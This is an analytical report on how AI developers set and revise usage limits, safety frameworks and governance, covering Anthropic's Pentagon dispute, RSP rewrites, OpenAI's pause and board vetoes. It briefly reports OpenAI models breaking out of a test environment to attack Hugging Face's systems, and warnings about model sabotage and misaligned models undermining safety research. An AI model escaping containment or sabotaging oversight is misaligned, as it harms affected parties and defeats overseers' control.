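In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, a statement of intent that is harder to enforce than a prohibition. It also gave Google no right to veto lawful operations and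 required Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, as amended | Google, as reported | xAI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Anthropic's usage policy | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Mass surveillance "not intended" without human oversight | No separate limit made public |
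| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | None where law or policy requires human control | "Not intended" without human oversight | No separate limit made public |
| Technical control | None that Anthropic could use | Cloud only, with OpenAI's classifiers | Filters that the government can ask Google to adjust | None made public |

### What the refusal cost and gained

The contract was worth only up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. The designation put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's yearly value, so a developer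 that considers only the contract will badly underestimate how much a government can harm its business.

Anthropic made that forecast while seeking relief, although Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it. Losses to that point were smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Judge Lin answered that her injunction had protected the company, so the evidence cannot show what the measures would have cost had they stayed in force.

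On 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Sensor Tower, an analytics company, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. Anthropic said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but that period also included its Super Bowl advertisements and a new model. The timing makes it very likely that the dispute caused the jump in downloads in late February, but it does not show how many of the new users stayed or paid.

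At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 417,000 extra subscribers for a full year to replace $100 million of revenue, which is plausible, but 8.3 million to replace $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in the months after the refusal, but it came mostly from businesses, many of them paying for help with programming, so the refusal probably explains little of the growth.

Anthropic also gained some goodwill in the AI industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in court in a personal capacity, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic competes for a few thousand researchers, so it may value that goodwill highly, though nobody has published an estimate of its worth.

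The department still got the AI it wanted despite the refusal, since OpenAI and xAI were ready to supply it almost at once. The refusal's clearest public benefit may be the change in OpenAI's contract. Few people would have read a clause on commercially acquired data before the dispute, but within days of the refusal, enough people were reading the clause that OpenAI asked for stricter wording.

### Money from the Gulf

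In July 2025, WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

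This position was looser than the company's earlier one. In 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, though an Abu Dhabi fund bought a large part of it.

Amodei considered building large data centres in the Gulf more dangerous than taking Gulf money, because the data centres would give those governments control over the hardware. He also saw that an investor without a vote or a board seat could gain influence because the company hoped for its money in the next round. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and to hold firm if investors asked for more.

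The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. There is no public evidence that either investor has asked Anthropic to change a usage limit. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders would probably not hear of a private request, and investors have little reason to make one while the company is doing what they want.

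Anthropic refused the Pentagon two weeks after its February funding round closed. The round had raised $30 billion, so the company could survive losing a good deal of government business. Investors also put pressure on a company, but their money can help it resist pressure from a government, which Amodei's critics tended to overlook. This protection lasts only until the company badly needs more investment.

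### Cloud companies as suppliers, shareholders and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could hurt Anthropic more than any Gulf fund could, because Anthropic depends on their computing power and could not move its computing elsewhere in a few weeks. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic and up to $20 billion more later, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next ten years.

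The partners' interests helped Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. All three would have lost revenue and part of the value of their investments if Hegseth's announcement had taken full effect. They continued to offer Claude for work unrelated to defence, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. But each also had a large defence business to protect. If the government had enforced the broad ban and the courts had upheld it, the partners would have had to choose between that business and Anthropic, and Anthropic could not have counted on their support.

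A partner can also press for tighter limits. In June 2026, Amazon reportedly took findings from its own tests of Fable 5 to the White House. Amazon would earn money from selling the model on its cloud and from its shares in Anthropic, so its warning deserves more attention than an ordinary rival's. But Amazon also develops its own models and wants good relations with the government, so it might have gained from the complaint. Its motives matter less if others can repeat the tests, and a government laboratory could check the findings within days because Fable 5 was on general sale.

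Going to the government also gives a partner leverage that its contract may not mention. Before handing over a model, a developer could agree with the partner on how to report dangerous findings. The partner might tell the developer first and wait five working days for an answer, but keep the right to tell a government safety institute immediately if the danger is urgent. The developer should not ask for a right to block reports, because the partner's silence would then no longer be evidence that its tests had found nothing dangerous.

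### Choices to make before the negotiation

A developer should choose a few limits before the customer depends on its model, and define them precisely. "Mass surveillance" could mean monitoring a million people or a thousand. A usable clause might forbid building profiles of more than a stated number of Americans without a court order for each person. The developer should also write down any exceptions in advance, so that nobody has to call its executives during an operation. It helps to state what would change the developer's mind. Anthropic's limit on weapons was based on concerns about reliability, so the company could have named the tests a future model would have to pass.

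The department will not let a company browse its classified prompts, but an inspector with a security clearance could check compliance by reading a random sample of sessions and reporting only whether any broke a usage limit. If one session in 1,000 did, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one in 100,000 did, the inspector would need to read about 300,000 sessions for the same chance.

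Sampling therefore works well for detecting mass surveillance, which takes many requests, but poorly for weapons, where a few requests can do great harm. For weapons, the inspector should check which systems the model can send instructions to. Neither check works if the department can run the model on a network the inspector does not know about, so the contract should list every place the model runs.

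Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth, too little time to estimate how much revenue a company can afford to lose. The estimate should include revenue from customers the government could scare away. In February 2026, Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, so losing $3 billion would have meant losing about a fifth of it. A developer that could not survive such a loss should reduce its dependence on the customer before announcing a limit, or should not present the limit as absolute.

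A contract can also make refusal less damaging for both sides. If the developer promises six months of service under the existing terms and help moving to a rival, the customer doesn't have to fear a sudden shutdown and has less excuse to use emergency powers. Anthropic offered such help during the negotiations. If the original contract had guaranteed it, the department would have found it harder to argue that a disagreement over terms was an urgent threat.

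## Changing a published commitment

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company published a rewritten safety framework. Anthropic kept its two usage limits that week, but the new framework dropped a broader commitment to pause development if the company could not make its models safe enough. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because work on the rewrite had begun long before.

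Changing a contract involves the customer, but a developer can change its own policy with only the approval that its rules require. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

Some revisions that loosen a rule are still improvements. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. It found that this schedule made teams test often instead of testing well, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Outsiders could assess the stated reason by checking whether later tests were better.

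Four questions help to tell a justified revision from a retreat:

- Has the developer learned something it could not have known when it made the commitment?
- Did it change the rule before the rule began to cost it much?
- Can outsiders check whatever replaces the old rule?
- Do people who relied on the old rule keep what the developer promised them?

### Three revisions compared

| | Old commitment | New wording | Reason given |
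|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Many future safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry; Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not to deploy models that pose more than "medium" risk after safeguards | OpenAI may deploy more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards, and may adjust those if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Rivals' releases may change the overall risk |
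| Google, February 2025 | Not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight, due diligence, and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in a global competition |

**Anthropic.** Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to pausing training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. Version 3.0 (2026) limits the commitment to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures.

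The old commitment had an exception too. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic rewrote the commitment before it needed this exception. In February 2026, it stated that rivals had not yet put it in that position.

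*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that before the rewrite Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. This matters most when the facts are uncertain, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Such doubt would have left the strict safeguards in place under the old rule, but now it leaves the company free to proceed.

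Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It kept its protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, and committed to maintaining them whatever rivals do. It had expected to require that its more capable models be protected against theft by state-backed hackers, but now only recommends this protection to the industry.

The timing of Anthropic's decision to remove one safety threshold counts against the company. On 10 February, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, its new policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of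 sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it now publishes Risk Reports on all its public models every three to six months. The public therefore still gets much of the analysis, but Anthropic no longer has to conclude that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead.

The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic reports on but does not treat as binding. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of them, including one to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. That report may well have contributed to the 30-day rule Anthropic introduced in June.

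Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance could see them, but now the group must include only at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

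A change to a threshold can be hard to judge. Version 3.3 raised the capability a model needs to cross the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but lowered the level of damage that counts. Before May, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Now it must be able to stand in for specialists of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred, but the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19. Anthropic said the change tracks the threat better, but readers can't tell from that whether the new threshold will require stronger safeguards earlier or later than the old one would have.

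OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows it to adjust its requirements in response to a rival, under four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the conditions make it better than an unconditional right to change its requirements. Their weakness is that OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

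The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a careless company's release creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe. Five other companies then loosen their own safeguards, and each adds an independent 1% chance. Each could report that it had made little difference, but together they would have raised the chance of a catastrophe to about 9.7%.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more basic objection that the framework seldom specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. A company can lower an unspecified standard without changing the published text. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate framework for its legal duties, and in August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again.

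Google ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people in a 2018 pledge. It made the pledge after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2025, Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with general principles, and a year later it reportedly signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose".

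Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. Its argument that democracies need good military AI is also serious, particularly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it supports only some work on weapons. The surveillance pledge had ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted norms, and it is hard to see why democracies would need that to lead. Google did not narrow the pledge or name conditions for restoring it, so this is the clearest retreat of the three changes.

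### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its commitment is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses development to build better safeguards while the others continue, the others take the lead. The careful developer can then no longer study the most capable models, and its advice has less influence. The world could end up in more danger than if that developer had continued.

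We can write down what this argument requires. Let *R* be the chance that other developers cause a catastrophe if the careful company pauses, and *r* the chance it adds by continuing without the safeguards. Let *k* be the share of the others' risk that it removes by staying at the front, through its research and influence. Continuing is safer only if

*R*(1 − *k*) + *r* < *R*, which means *k* > *r*/*R*

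If *R* is 5% and *r* is 1%, the company must remove more than a fifth of everyone else's risk to justify continuing. If *r* is 0.1%, removing a little over a fiftieth is enough. If its own model is as dangerous as all the others together, no amount of influence can justify going ahead. The argument is therefore weakest when a company's own model has become very dangerous, which is the case the pause commitment was for.

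Nobody has measured *k*. Anthropic's best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had done so by the time of the rewrite. But Anthropic gained this influence by making strict commitments, so it can't assume the influence will last after it loosens them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

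The argument also assumes that nobody responds to the pause. A company that gives up revenue because it considers its own model too dangerous sends a more convincing warning than a report would, and might persuade governments to act. However, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but found a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Governments might well ignore a pause based on such results, which is a good reason not to expect much from one. But a company that cannot show its model is safe also has a reason to be careful.

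OpenAI tested part of the argument in August 2026. The previous month, its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. When a model reaches that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

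In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

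OpenAI was still among the leading developers that autumn, so pausing alone for a few weeks did not let less careful companies take over. Its chief scientist also used the pause to call for ways to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and countries. But the pause was short and partial. Some training of Astra continued under the new controls, although "halt further development", read literally, required OpenAI to stop it until the company had specified its Critical standard. A company that had to wait two years for better security would lose much more.

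Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only a conditional commitment. It gives no reason to go ahead when a company has a long lead, or when its rivals would stop too. Anthropic accepts this, since it still promises to delay in exactly those two situations. But its old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so the collective action problem alone does not explain why it needed a new policy.

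Anthropic's other reasons explain the rewrite better. Its old policy pointed towards security that could stop attacks by the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present. Williams and Freund add that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop. A company that would suffer badly from an honest test result may start to interpret results in its own favour. This is a drawback of strict rules, but Anthropic could have reduced it by having outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

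Almost any company could use the argument at any time. Of five leading developers, four can point to one that is less careful, and the fifth can claim that it needs to catch up before anyone will listen to it. To prevent this, a company using the argument should have to name the rival, the model and the missing safeguard. OpenAI's clause comes close to requiring this. Anthropic's old footnote required the company to identify a rival near a threshold, but its new policy lets it proceed without identifying anyone.

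Anthropic replies that it never gave up the option of pausing. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. That is probably sincere, but a company can keep such a promise by considering a pause and deciding against it. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought it better to be honest about that. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the old commitment was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz likewise treats whether the company broke its promises as a matter of trust, separate from whether the new policy is better.

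An honest weaker rule is better than a strict one that the company would abandon under pressure, but Anthropic had a third option. It could have kept the pause commitment, moved the footnote into the main text and let the Trust decide when the exception applied.

### What the law requires

American law lets a developer change its rules more freely for data it has yet to collect than for data it already holds. The FTC applied this principle long before it warned AI companies in 2024 about quiet, retroactive changes. In 2004, it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' details, then rewrote its policy and rented out details it had collected under the old one. The company had to give up the $4,608 it had earned. In 2023, the genetic-testing company 1Health.io paid $75,000 after the FTC accused it of a similar retroactive change.

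These penalties are tiny, and both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the principle. The FTC can also make a company delete its models, as it did in 2021 with the photo app company Everalbum, which had trained models on users' pictures. Losing a model this way could cost an AI developer far more than a fine. However, the agency may now be less inclined to act, since in December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

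California's SB 53 is more specific about safety commitments. It requires a large developer to publish its framework and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore loosen a rule before explaining why, and the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

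Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The penalty for breaking a framework may therefore apply only to the documents written for SB 53. The rule against misleading statements is broader, so a developer that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could still violate that rule.

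The federal government has tried to limit such state laws. Congress considered banning state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop the proposal. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, so developers must follow that law unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their most capable models for serious incidents during training and testing.

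The European Union goes further: its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their competitors do. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, agree to keep a safety framework and record how and why they change it. They must also send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could therefore drop a voluntary promise to pause and still have a legal duty in Europe to control the same risk.

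Data-protection law restricts changes to privacy terms more tightly. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must tell people before it starts. If it relied on their consent for the original purpose, it needs new consent. Otherwise, it generally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

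### A procedure for revising a commitment

The law leaves developers a lot of room to revise commitments badly. A developer that wants people to believe its next commitment should do more:

1. **State the reason.** Give the evidence as well, and if the reason is a rival's conduct, name the rival and what it did.
2. **Publish a comparison.** Show the old and new texts together, with every deletion marked.
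3. **Give notice.** Let a stricter rule take effect at once, but announce a looser one at least 60 days ahead, so that customers, staff and regulators can object.
4. **Protect data already collected.** Keep it under the old rule unless the person actively agrees to the new one. A pre-set switch is not enough.
5. **Record who approved it.** Name the people who proposed and approved the change, and publish any formal objection.
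6. **Say what would restore the old rule.** Set a date for checking whether those conditions have arrived.

Anthropic handled the first step well in its February 2026 rewrite. It published a long explanation in which it admitted where the old policy had failed, although it did not name any rival whose conduct made pausing alone too dangerous.

Anthropic did worse on the next two. Its change log links to marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, the biggest change, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves or wait for somebody like Williams and Freund to do it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to update the public text before any change took effect and to record the differences in a change log. It published version 3.0 on the day the new version took effect, and in the change log it described the update as a comprehensive rewrite and linked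 to the explanation. That meets the old promise only on a generous reading. Version 3.0 relaxed the promise so that publication on the effective date is enough.

The rewrite did not change how Anthropic handles users' data, but a model already in training raises a similar problem. Anthropic could have kept the old thresholds for Opus 4.6 and every other model it was then training. It would have been bound by the AI research threshold for a few more months, but nobody could have suspected it of removing the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

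Anthropic's rules specify who had to approve the change, but its announcement did not report the board's vote or the Trust's advice. Publishing both would have been especially useful because the Trust exists partly to consider more than the company's commercial interests.

For the last step, Anthropic could have added a single paragraph promising to restore its general commitment to pause once every developer with a model less than six months behind its own had published an equivalent commitment, or once a law bound them all. It could have named those developers and checked each January whether they had done so. Its lawyers would have had to make sure that the offer complied with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations that partly overlap with this proposal, but those promises apply only to future, highly capable models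 and depend on its own confidential judgment of its rivals. With a public condition, rivals would have known what they had to do, and outsiders could have seen which of them had refused.

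## Giving people inside the company the power to refuse

Outsiders do not know whether anyone on Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust objected to the February 2026 rewrite. The publicly known refusals are weak evidence of internal checks, which matter when the chief executive wants to go ahead and somebody else thinks the company should not. Amodei, for example, turned down the Pentagon himself, so nobody had to overrule him.

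### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance profit against a public purpose. In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, it describes that purpose as developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form protects directors who turn down a profitable deal, because an investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over the decision.

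Delaware's public benefit corporation law requires directors to balance profit against other interests, but it does not require them to turn anything down. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, and courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. A person harmed by a model cannot sue the directors for breaching this duty. How directors use this freedom therefore depends on who chooses them.

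The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds one Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow those of public shareholders. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

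According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no vote, so their leverage comes from supplying computing power.

Anthropic's filing is less direct about what the mission might cost investors. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. Lawyers write a prospectus largely to avoid lawsuits, so its tone is weak evidence of what the directors would do.

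### How the trust could stop a release

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees could not simply forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. By contrast, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

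The two descriptions are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees would then have to persuade the directors to vote against the plan. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day, so the trust is better suited to slow decisions, such as a merger or a policy rewrite, than to a launch.

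The trust's majority also has a weak point. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

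Suppose the trust replaces all four of its directors to stop the release, but the committee objects to the removal of the designated director and the employees agree. The designated director then stays, and the trust has only three new directors. The designated director can join the three directors the founders elected to outvote them four to three. The founders and employees could thus together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz warns.

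The trust had not secured its majority even before this rule took effect. In early October 2026, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one empty seat, which the trust had not filled since May. The chief executive could break a tie. Trustees who wanted to stop a release that month would first have had to fill the empty seat.

Shareholders can also end the trust. According to 凤凰网, this requires the support of 85% of ordinary shareholders, so owners of just over 15% could block it. At the time of the filing, the founders owned about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, and would have needed few other shareholders to stop such a vote. The trust can also dissolve itself with the board's approval.

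AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* earlier objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The prospectus partly answers this by making clear that ordinary investors cannot outvote the trust on most of the board. But there is no public case of the trust stopping a decision that executives wanted, so the rest of the objection stands.

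Much depends on the trustees, who choose their own successors, although the founders helped to pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four trustees in October were experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire technical advisers, and choosing directors mostly takes judgment about people, but somebody still has to recognise that a launch is dangerous before anyone can vote to stop it.

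### OpenAI's board before and after 2025

The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had this kind of power, with full legal authority and no shareholders to answer to. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

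An independent review later found that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. It showed that a board with full legal power can lose within a week if the staff side with the chief executive. The directors made this more likely by giving little explanation for their decision.

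OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Anthropic's employees would face a similar conflict in a vote on the designated director. An employee who owns $5 million of shares and expects a cautious board to lower the price by 10% would risk $500,000 by voting for the trust's candidate. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its mission and might accept that risk, but nobody has tested whether they would.

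In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with California's attorney general that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission against shareholders' interests.

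| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects four; the founders' share normally decides the other three | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Who outside management can stop a release | The board, through its general powers | The board, and the foundation's safety committee |
| How others could weaken this | An employee vote on one seat, or an 85% shareholder vote to end the trust | A change to the agreement with the attorney general |
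| Main doubt | Slow, and never used against management in public | Many directors serve on both boards |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has the stronger veto over a launch because it can block a model directly, without first replacing anyone. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement for Anthropic to refer launch decisions to its board. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

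The weakness at OpenAI is that many of the people who govern the foundation also govern the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

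The agreement may not last either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made a share sale difficult. The attorneys general could refuse, which gives the foundation's powers some protection that a private contract would not.

In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that the company can stop work, but not that the committee could force an unwilling chief executive to stop. OpenAI could partly resolve this uncertainty without revealing secrets by publishing how many times a year the committee delays a release or demands changes.

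### The safety board and the test in India

Before these arrangements existed, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without getting the board's approval.

The *New York Times* reported the test in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later. Kokotajlo said that even after users reported strange behaviour, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch.

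OpenAI's leaders did not tell the company's own directors about the breach. According to *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman, an employee stopped one director in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which Altman had not mentioned.

Of the release authorities discussed here, only the joint board has had a publicly confirmed test, and the board failed it. It could withhold approval, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it anyway. A developer can address this weakness by setting its servers not to load a new model for outside users until the safety board has signed for that exact version. An executive could still order engineers to remove this restriction, but several people would know about the order and have a record of it.

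### What a veto needs

The person with the veto needs accurate information. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found the safety board had approved only one. Toner has said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A reviewer with a veto should therefore be able to get test results directly from the staff who ran the tests.

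Even those results may become less reliable. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It added that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

A reviewer also needs time. If the company has announced a launch for Thursday and the test results arrive on Wednesday, the reviewer can only approve the launch or publicly embarrass the company. OpenAI's staff faced a milder version of this problem when they had about a week to test the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. The review period should start when the final version is ready, and the launch date should move if the model changes.

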